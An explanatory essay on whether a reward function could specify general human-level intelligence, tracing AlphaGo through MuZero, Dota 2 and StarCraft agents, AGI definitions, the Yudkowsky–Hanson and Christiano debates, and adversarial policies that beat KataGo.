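# Whether Reward Functions Can Specify General Human-Level Intelligence

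## What is a reward function, and what would it mean for one to specify general intelligence?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. For a board game, the rule can be short. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the one used for AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. With this reward alone, it learned to play all three games better than any person.

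Nobody has a reward function for the rest of life as simple as win-or-lose is for Go. A person cooks, argues, comforts a friend, fills in a tax return and learns a new trade at forty, and it is far from obvious what would count as winning. The question is whether some reward function could still specify human-level intelligence in general, as win-or-lose did for skill at Go. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the words "general" and "specify" loosely, and defining them requires some of the field's vocabulary.

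### Agents, rewards and returns

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes the basic loop in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new observation. An observation counts as a state of the environment if it contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and it may involve chance.

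In reinforcement learning, the agent is smaller than the body of the robot or animal. A robot's motors and sensors count as part of the environment, and so does the machinery that computes the reward, even when it is inside the robot. Sutton and Barto place the reward computation in the environment because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

Their examples show how people write rewards in practice. A robot learning to walk gets a reward in proportion to its forward motion. A robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, so it scores higher by escaping sooner. A robot that collects empty drink cans in an office gets +1 per can, and −3 whenever its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. The sizes of the rewards matter as well as their signs. A rescue at −3 cancels the reward for three cans, so one more search on a low battery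 can be a reasonable gamble, but at −300 it would be reasonable only if running out were almost impossible.

The same chapter warns against using the reward to pass on advice. A chess program should earn reward only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total of the rewards over time. Often later rewards count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted return is

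G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it two jobs. It keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends, provided γ is below 1, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in fifteen steps and 0.84 to one that takes seventeen. Another way to read γ is as a bet on survival: the agent behaves as if everything might end at the next step with probability 1 − γ.

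The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each situation if it follows a given policy from then on. Much of the theory assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step, not on the whole history.

### A corridor with a prize

A simple example is an agent in a corridor of three cells. It starts in cell 1, at the left end, and can step left or right. If it steps left from cell 1, it hits the wall and stays where it is. The episode ends when it goes through a door beyond cell 3. Every step gives a reward of −1, and going through the door adds 10, so the step through the door gives a total reward of 9.

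A policy that always steps right gets rewards of −1, −1 and 9, for a return of 7 without discounting. A second policy chooses each step by a fair coin toss. From cell 1, it takes 12 steps on average to get out. Each step subtracts 1 from the return and getting out adds 10, so the expected return is −2. The values of all three cells under the two policies are as follows.

| Starting cell | Always right, γ = 1 | Coin toss, γ = 1 | Always right, γ = 0.9 | Coin toss, γ = 0.9 |
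|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −2 | 5.39 | −1.85 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 7.10 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 9.00 | 3.98 |

An agent that always steps left never finds the door. Without discounting (γ = 1), its return falls forever, while with γ = 0.9 it settles at −10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so in cells 1 and 2 stepping right is no better than stepping left, since both give a reward of −1. Without discounting or a step penalty, the coin-tossing agent does exactly as well as the agent that walks straight to the door, because both eventually collect 10.

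A learning agent starts without these numbers. One common method, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate of each cell's value and, after every step, moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next cell. Suppose all three estimates start at zero, there is no discounting, and each correction goes halfway. After one walk to the right, the estimates for cells 1, 2 and 3 are −0.5, −0.5 and 4.5. After a second, they are −1, 1.5 and 6.75. The prize first affects the estimate for the cell beside the door, then reaches one cell further back with each walk. With enough walks, the estimates approach 7, 8 and 9. This is quick in a corridor, but in a large world with a rare reward, an agent may wander for a very long time before it first finds the reward and can start updating its estimates to reflect it.

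### Narrow, general, human-level, superhuman

"General human-level intelligence" describes both the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems on both, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. A narrow system handles a clearly bounded task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is measured against people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent writers. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, the next level is the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

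On this grid, Go programs rank near the top for performance but at the bottom for range. The full table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces and extends, puts AlphaGo at the 99th-percentile level and its successor AlphaZero at the superhuman level, both in the narrow column. Calling a system "superhuman" therefore tells us little unless we also know which tasks it was rated on.

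Dividing AI systems into narrow and general is crude, because systems vary in how many tasks they can do. *AI as IA* (2025) discusses Nick Bostrom's idea of a superintelligence confined to one domain, and points out that Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was narrower than AlphaZero, which played three games. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the narrow/general split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and propose five grades of generality, the highest being an agent that can do the whole suite of human cognitive tasks.

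The meaning of "human-level" depends on which humans are used for comparison. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, while Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would test people and machines on the same tasks across ten faculties, among them memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and report where the machine falls in the human range on each. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and combines the results into a single score, on which 100% is AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model when the scoring was done, got 57%, but the overall score doesn't show that it got full marks on two of the ten abilities and zero on one.

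Some writers reject the human-level standard altogether. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define a theoretical property, because there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed budget of time or computing power. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that calling it general is partly self-flattery. Both objections are fair if one wants a theorem about human-level intelligence. They matter less to the question of whether a machine could do what people do, since that question already compares machines with people.

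*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) defines a human-level general system as one that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superhuman general system, or artificial superintelligence, is better than people at virtually everything they do or care about. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it only plays Go. A superintelligence should reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues also expect the first human-level system to be far above the human median on many tasks, because current models already are.

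All of this rests on a disagreement about what intelligence is. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". That definition fits reinforcement learning, where the reward stands in for the goal, but it does not require breadth, so a Go program counts as somewhat intelligent. Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts, which a Go program lacks. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by economic output, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine such proposals, including one that requires only breadth and under which the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI.

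### Three meanings of "specify"

A reward function could specify general intelligence by expressing what a generally intelligent agent ought to do. It could also score general intelligence itself, giving more intelligent agents higher numbers. Or it could seem unrelated to intelligence, but still produce it as a by-product when an agent learns to maximise the reward.

In Go, a reward of +1 for winning expresses the aim of the game, its average against strong opponents measures a player's skill, and maximising it produced that skill. It is natural to expect a single reward to do all three in other domains.

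A reward function can express exactly what an agent should do without training producing general intelligence. Suppose a family writes a reward for a household robot that ranks every way of running their home exactly as they would. Clean floors count, the baby's sleep counts for more, and a broken vase is worse than a month of dust. Training may still fail because the robot may never stumble on the behaviour that earns a high return. If the home is a bare studio flat, training may also succeed without producing general intelligence, because a robot that mops in a spiral could collect nearly all the available reward.

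The robot's reward could instead be its score on a sound test of general intelligence, a single number based on thousands of varied tasks. The family could learn from the score how capable the robot is, but they care about what it does, and a capable robot might still leave the dishes unwashed. Having such a test also doesn't provide a way to train the robot. A new robot that fails every task scores zero whatever it tries, so it has nothing to learn from.

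Silver and colleagues' version of the robot works in a kitchen, and its only reward is cleanliness, perhaps judged by an occasional human inspection. This reward poorly captures what a family wants, since a kitchen stays cleanest if nobody cooks in it. It is an even worse measure of intelligence, because a good dishwasher would score well. Yet they suggest that maximising cleanliness in a real kitchen would require perception, memory, motor control, enough language to predict a mess from conversation, and enough social skill to get small children to make less mess. If they are right, a crude reward could produce abilities that nobody specified.

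The reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, is that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward. The reward-is-enough hypothesis, which Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton published in 2021, is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. The first is about expressing goals and the second about producing abilities, and *Reward is enough* warns readers in a footnote not to confuse them. The paper also notes that, in principle, a suitable reward could induce any behaviour, for instance by rewarding an agent for each object it identifies correctly. The 2021 hypothesis is meant to be much stronger, in that the abilities should appear even when the reward is for something else.

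Neither hypothesis includes a way to score intelligence. The best-known proposal for scoring it is the Legg–Hutter measure, which Genewein and colleagues use as their theoretical basis. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, giving more weight to simpler tasks.

It is still easy to confuse expressing a goal as a reward with producing an agent that can achieve it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which goals reduce to rewards, and sets Sutton's hypothesis beside McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. If that definition is right and every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Solving it, however, means having an agent that can maximise whatever reward it receives, in whatever world it finds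 itself. The claim that rewards can express every goal gives no reason to think that training on any particular reward would create such an agent.

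## How did game-playing systems become superhuman from a win-or-lose reward?

A win-or-lose reward carries very little information. In Go, it arrives once, after about 150 moves, and doesn't show which moves were good. A program can't try every continuation because there are roughly 250 legal moves in each position, which makes about 10³⁶⁰ possible games of that length, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind built a series of programs that learned from this reward to play much better than any professional, though the first also relied heavily on human games.

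### AlphaGo's two networks

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to search fewer positions. A policy network takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability, so the program can ignore most of the 250 legal moves. A value network takes in a position and estimates who will win, so the program doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game.

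The team first trained the policy network to imitate human players by predicting their moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it predicted 57% of moves correctly, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.

The team introduced the reward only after training the imitator. They copied the imitator and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This is a form of self-play, in which an agent's opponent is a current or past copy of the agent. The only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. Training made every move on the winning side slightly more likely and every move on the losing side slightly less likely. This rule is crude because winners also play bad moves, but over many games good moves appear more often on the winning side. The improved network beat the imitator in more than 80% of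 their games.

Self-play also supplied the data for the value network. An earlier attempt to train it on complete human games had failed because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results. The team generated new self-play games and took one position from each, 30 million in all, which nearly eliminated the memorisation.

### How the search picks a move

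Before each move, AlphaGo ran many simulations, each one a walk down the tree of possible continuations. At every position s along the way, the walk took the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through this move. P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and the sum under the root counts the tries of all moves b from the same position. The constant k sets how much the search explores. A move that the network gave a high probability therefore starts with a large bonus, but the bonus shrinks as the search keeps trying the move, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q.

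Suppose k is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to three moves.

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The next simulation tries C, which looks poor but has had only one visit. If it leads to a position worth −0.3, the average for C falls to −0.1, its bonus falls to about a third, and the search goes back to A. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

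AlphaGo evaluated each new position in the tree with the value network and by playing the game out quickly with a fast, weak policy. Giving the two evaluations equal weight worked best. The network trained to imitate human moves provided better prior move probabilities, P, than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. The team guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had narrowed the network's choices to a single move.

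In October 2015 this program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none.

### AlphaGo Zero and the fate of one game

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. That version had first learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, starting from random play. It used a single network to produce both the move probabilities p and the value v, and it dropped the quick playouts.

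The method depends on search choosing better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to copy what the search preferred, the better network makes the next search stronger, and so on. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the final result for the player whose turn it is, and v is the network's prediction of that result. In the second, π is the share of search visits each move received, and the term is smallest when the network's probabilities p match those shares. The third term penalises large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers, which discourages the network from memorising.

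In a self-play game of 200 moves, for example, the same program plays both colours. On each turn it runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, plays a move, and stores the position with the visit shares π. For the first 30 moves it chooses moves in proportion to their visits so that games differ, and after that it plays the most visited move. The positions are stored without z, the game's result, because the game isn't over yet.

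After White wins, the program sets z for all 200 positions: +1 for the 100 with White to move and −1 for the 100 with Black to move. Move 3 gets the same full value as move 199. The result reaches every position after a single game, whereas in the previous section's corridor the prize spread back only one cell per walk.

Some of these labels are misleading. If Black is ahead until a blunder at move 151 loses the game, the earlier positions with Black to move are still labeled −1. If the network had valued one of them at 0.4, its squared error is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, and training lowers the estimate, away from the correct value. Other games raise it again. If the player to move wins 70% of games from positions like this one, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After enough games, v is close to the expected result, so a blunder shows up as a sudden change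 in v from one position to the next, even though the reward only scores whole games.

The reward enters the loss only through z, and it affects the network's choice of moves indirectly, by improving the value estimates that steer the search. If the search in the table had stopped at 100 visits, the visit shares would be 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and training would move the network's probabilities towards them from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

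### Results in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. When the two played a match after 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while its opponent used 48. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting system then played AlphaGo Master, which had started from human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

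Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but within a day that player was beating it. The self-taught player rediscovered standard corner sequences, then dropped some of them for new ones. It came to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

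Much of the strength came from search during play. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero dropped the tricks that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and counted a draw as 0. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under two. These times are a poor measure of how much practice the program needed, because 5,000 TPUs were generating games and 64 more were training the network.

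| Program | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Fan Hui | 5 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4 | – | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo, 2016 | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

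Stockfish judged positions by features that people had designed and tuned, and it examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 a second but was better at choosing which ones to examine. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. Only the method was general, though, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, including chess and shogi.

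### MuZero learned the rules

AlphaZero's search still needed the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues replaced the rules in all three uses with a model that the program learned from experience.

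The first part of MuZero's network turns what it observes into a list of numbers. The second part takes that list and an imagined move, and returns a new list and a predicted reward. The third part predicts move probabilities and a value from each list. Training only requires the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities for five steps ahead to match what happened and what the search recommended, so the numbers can represent the game in any way that helps with planning, even if they don't describe a board.

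MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm learned 57 Atari video games, in which players score points throughout the game and the algorithm had no rules to search with. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best system on 42 of the 57 games.

This removed one thing people had to supply, but they still had to supply the reward. The real games still followed the game's rules, which determined the legal moves in the current position and, at the end, who had won. MuZero learned to predict the reward from examples the game provided.

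### Why the reward was easy to write

A computer can calculate the result of a Go game exactly, without human judgment, but the scoring rules must be chosen with care. The rules people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, and a beginner program can stop at almost any point. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a score for any final position, and its games lasted at most 722 moves. It played its matches under ordinary Chinese rules.

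Go also has a perfect simulator that is cheap to run. The three-day run completed about 19 games a second, and the only expense of losing one was electricity. Because a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, everything the program learned in training still held when it played a person. A simulated kitchen only approximates a real one, so lessons learned there may not transfer as well.

Self-play gives the program an opponent of equal strength. A program that moves at random would lose every game to Lee Sedol, so every outcome z would be −1 and the results would not distinguish its better moves from its worse ones. It wins about half its games against a copy of itself, so the results are informative from the start, and they stay informative because the opponent improves at the same rate.

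There are few ways to win at Go without playing well, and few tasks outside games have a reward this hard to exploit. The program can only place stones or pass, and whatever it gains its opponent loses. A trick may work for a while, but the opponent is a copy of the program that trains on the same games and can learn to counter it. AlphaGo similarly trained against a pool of its earlier versions, which kept it from specialising in beating one opponent.

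### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

By 2019 OpenAI and DeepMind had both applied self-play to commercial video games, where some of these advantages are weaker. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete on a map they can only partly see. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. The result is still exact, but credit for it must be divided among over a hundred times as many decisions as in Go.

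OpenAI used reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for signs of progress toward the goal. Team members who knew the game drew up the list of rewards. Winning was worth 5, a hero's death −1, each unit of gold 0.006, and destroying a defensive tower between 2.25 and 4.5. At those rates, 1,000 gold is worth more than the win. Sutton and Barto warn against putting this sort of advice into a reward. A program could in principle learn to pursue gold and neglect winning. One form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but OpenAI Five's was only loosely modelled on it and had no such guarantee.

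The team had to correct its list of rewards. It set a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy hero, because the gold and experience from a kill already earned large rewards. Players grow much more powerful as a game goes on, so the team reduced every reward by 40% for each ten minutes of play, except the reward for winning, to keep training from concentrating on the late game. A setting called team spirit controlled how much each hero shared in its teammates' rewards, and it rose during training until the heroes shared all rewards equally.

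OpenAI also subtracted the opposing side's average reward from each hero's reward. This kept the agents from finding situations in which both sides gain (OpenAI, 2018), as they might by gathering gold without fighting. In Go, the win-or-lose reward already rules this out. Mistakes are also easier to miss in a reward with more terms. OpenAI later found that a version good enough to beat amateur teams had been training with a bug that heavily penalised reaching level 25.

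OpenAI tested a win-or-lose reward, without reward shaping, on its earlier bot for one-against-one Dota. The bot learned about ten times more slowly than with shaping, stalled for a while, and reached semi-professional level, below the best shaped version. Berner and colleagues also ran a small test on the five-player game. Agents rewarded only for the result needed far more practice than agents trained with shaping, but they still learned to beat a hand-scripted bot consistently. They were weak early in a game and better at coordinating fights near the end, which fits with learning that starts from the final result and gradually extends to earlier play. Shaping therefore sped up learning, but it is unclear how well a full-size run with only a win-or-lose reward would have done.

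The full system trained for ten months. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. The system played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules chose which items to buy.

StarCraft II, a war game in which each player runs an economy and an army, caused more trouble for self-play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described AlphaStar, whose basic reward was the same as AlphaZero's. But strategies in StarCraft can beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest copy may cycle through them forever, forgetting how to beat strategies it used to beat. DeepMind instead set up a league of almost 900 saved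 players. The main agents played more often against past opponents that tended to beat them, and other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

The larger difficulty was finding good strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse as soon as it builds a few aircraft and handles them badly, so the reward discourages it from experimenting. It is also very unlikely to stumble on a sequence of thousands of steps that builds an air force and uses it well. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then penalized it for departing from the behavior it had learned by imitation, and its main agents sometimes received extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game.

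The finished agents reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of players on the official European server. In smaller experiments, removing the human data lowered the agent's rating from 1,540 to 149. The game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418 on the same scale.

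## Is superhuman play evidence that superhuman general AI is possible?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo's win signalled that researchers had the techniques to start on real scientific problems. He added that DeepMind is still building on AlphaGo in its work towards AGI. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) is more cautious, calling AlphaZero a remarkable step towards general AI but still a long way from it.

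These views are compatible, because the case from Go to general AI combines several claims. One is that human skill is not the upper limit of skill. Another is that a simple, general learning method can beat centuries of accumulated human knowledge. People also take Go to show that a machine can go from worse than the best humans to far better very quickly. The last claim is that all this could happen to intelligence as a whole, which no result in a board game can establish without further premises.

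### Room above the best humans

AlphaGo showed that top professionals did not play close to perfect Go, and that a program that started from human games could do much better than the people it copied. Before then, someone could reasonably have doubted both. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, a game AlphaGo won. Almost every commentator said no human would play that move, and DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

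Chess programs are now far stronger than the best human players. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best program of 2024 an Elo rating of 3,643, compared with 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever. That difference implies the program would score nearly 99% against Carlsen at his peak, though the comparison is rough because programs and people are rated in separate pools.

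Extending the evidence from superhuman play to another task assumes that the best humans can be surpassed at that task. They can't be at noughts and crosses, which any careful adult already plays perfectly. The value of the extra skill also matters. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that AlphaZero could beat all of humanity combined at chess, yet it mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years and found no secret shortcut to winning. Small improvements add up to a win in chess because there is an opponent to beat, but they might hardly be noticeable in a job that people already do nearly as well as anyone could.

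Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume in their safety plan that AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable humans. They offer superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi only as a proof of concept. They also cite two examples from outside board games: IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. To extend the argument from these few tasks to many, they claim that AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman skill should appear in more areas. They add that they looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at the human level and found none.

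They admit that their evidence for this last claim is "somewhat anecdotal". It is enough to justify a safety plan, which requires only that the possibility be credible, but it would be weak support for a forecast. They also mention an argument that doesn't depend on games. AI systems that were only as good as people could still achieve things that people cannot, because a company could run huge numbers of them at high speed.

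### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson doubted that a system's basic design mattered much. He expected AI to need large stores of knowledge about each field, and specialised parts from many companies that traded with one another, so no single laboratory would get far ahead.

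AlphaGo Zero looked like a counterexample. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published in October 2017, Yudkowsky stressed that the program had become stronger by discarding everything people knew about Go. A single laboratory had built it, with a simpler design than its predecessors. Yudkowsky had lost money betting against progress this fast.

Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But people had learned from the same closed system, and it still took them centuries. His argument for general AI was that if progress had to be slow, specific to each field and dependent on a large market of suppliers, then progress in Go should have been like that too.

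Hanson replied that computer science already had plenty of simple tools that were superhuman at something. Programs sort lists and fit lines to data far better than any person, and nobody takes this as a sign of general intelligence. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most real problems, he argued, need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complications is usually the hard part. A system able to do most of the mental work in an economy would be closer in scope to a nation than to a single product, and nations advance through many small improvements, whereas one clever idea can transform a product. Hanson would look to broad systems, such as the human brain, for evidence about how complex a broad system has to be.

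Hanson is right that one narrow success is weak evidence about how complicated broad systems must be, but the comparison with sorting lists understates what AlphaGo Zero achieved. Earlier Go programs were complicated combinations of parts, and AlphaGo Zero replaced them with a single learned network and a search. Nearly the same method then worked for other board games and for Atari. One reader of the exchange suggested a fair test of Yudkowsky's view, which is whether AI systems keep becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex. The progress from Go to Atari fits that pattern, but it happened over a short period and only in games.

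Shah and colleagues cite a 2019 essay in which Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power are the most effective by a large margin. His examples extend beyond chess and Go to speech recognition and computer vision. In all of them, researchers had either a vast supply of data or a simulator, so applying his conclusion to every kind of work assumes that the experience to learn from will be available there too.

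### Three days or thirty years

AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in three days, but that was one training run, done once researchers had the method, the chips and decades of earlier work to draw on. The field as a whole took much longer. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They did not pass the best player until 2017. The three days are a better guide to how fast a finished method could learn a new field, while the thirty years between passing beginners and passing the best player are a better guide to how long the method may take to find.

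Even the size of AlphaGo's jump is disputed. Yudkowsky debated it in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI to improve fairly smoothly. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of that trend. Part of the gain came from using more computing power during play, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences between strong programs. Christiano's final guess was that DeepMind was about ten years ahead.

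Christiano thought this impressive but not very informative about general AI, because few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind and a lot of easy progress remained. Large jumps become rarer once a technology is valuable and many well-funded groups are competing to improve it. Yudkowsky distrusted the choice of measure and thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was a huge leap on any sensible scale. More importantly, Yudkowsky expected general AI to arrive as an invention that works once it crosses some threshold, rather than through an industry's steady improvements.

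By the end, they disagreed more about whether other AI progress would resemble progress in Go than about Go itself. Christiano accepted that AI would improve extremely fast if its ability to improve AI grew the way AlphaZero's play did. AlphaZero's results in Go don't show whether it would. Shah and colleagues, like Christiano, assume there will be no large jumps in general ability without large jumps in computing power or research effort, although both could grow very quickly if AI takes over the research.

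### Superhuman at one thing

Morris and colleagues classify AlphaZero, AlphaFold and Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI" and list superhuman general AI as "not yet achieved". The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat relied on hand-designed features, so a program can be superhuman in one domain without using a method that would work in any other.

To be rated superhuman as a general AI, a system must perform at a superhuman level on most cognitive tasks, including knowing when to ask for help. AlphaZero falls short even within board games, because it needed a separate network for each game.

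One could try to build a general system by combining narrow ones with a program that picks the right one for each task. The result would cover only the tasks that somebody thought to include, and each narrow system would need its own reward.

### How an amateur beat a superhuman program

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo.

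The adversary learned from wins and losses, as KataGo had, but it played against frozen copies of KataGo that could not learn from their defeats. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. It began against older, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if the game were over. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, KataGo got no points for that territory because the stray stones were still there. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then barred KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

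A second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captured the ring by filling every empty point touching it, which in Go removes the stones from the board. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search helped KataGo, but not enough to stop the attack from working.

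| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the adversary played Go so badly that it lost to human amateurs.

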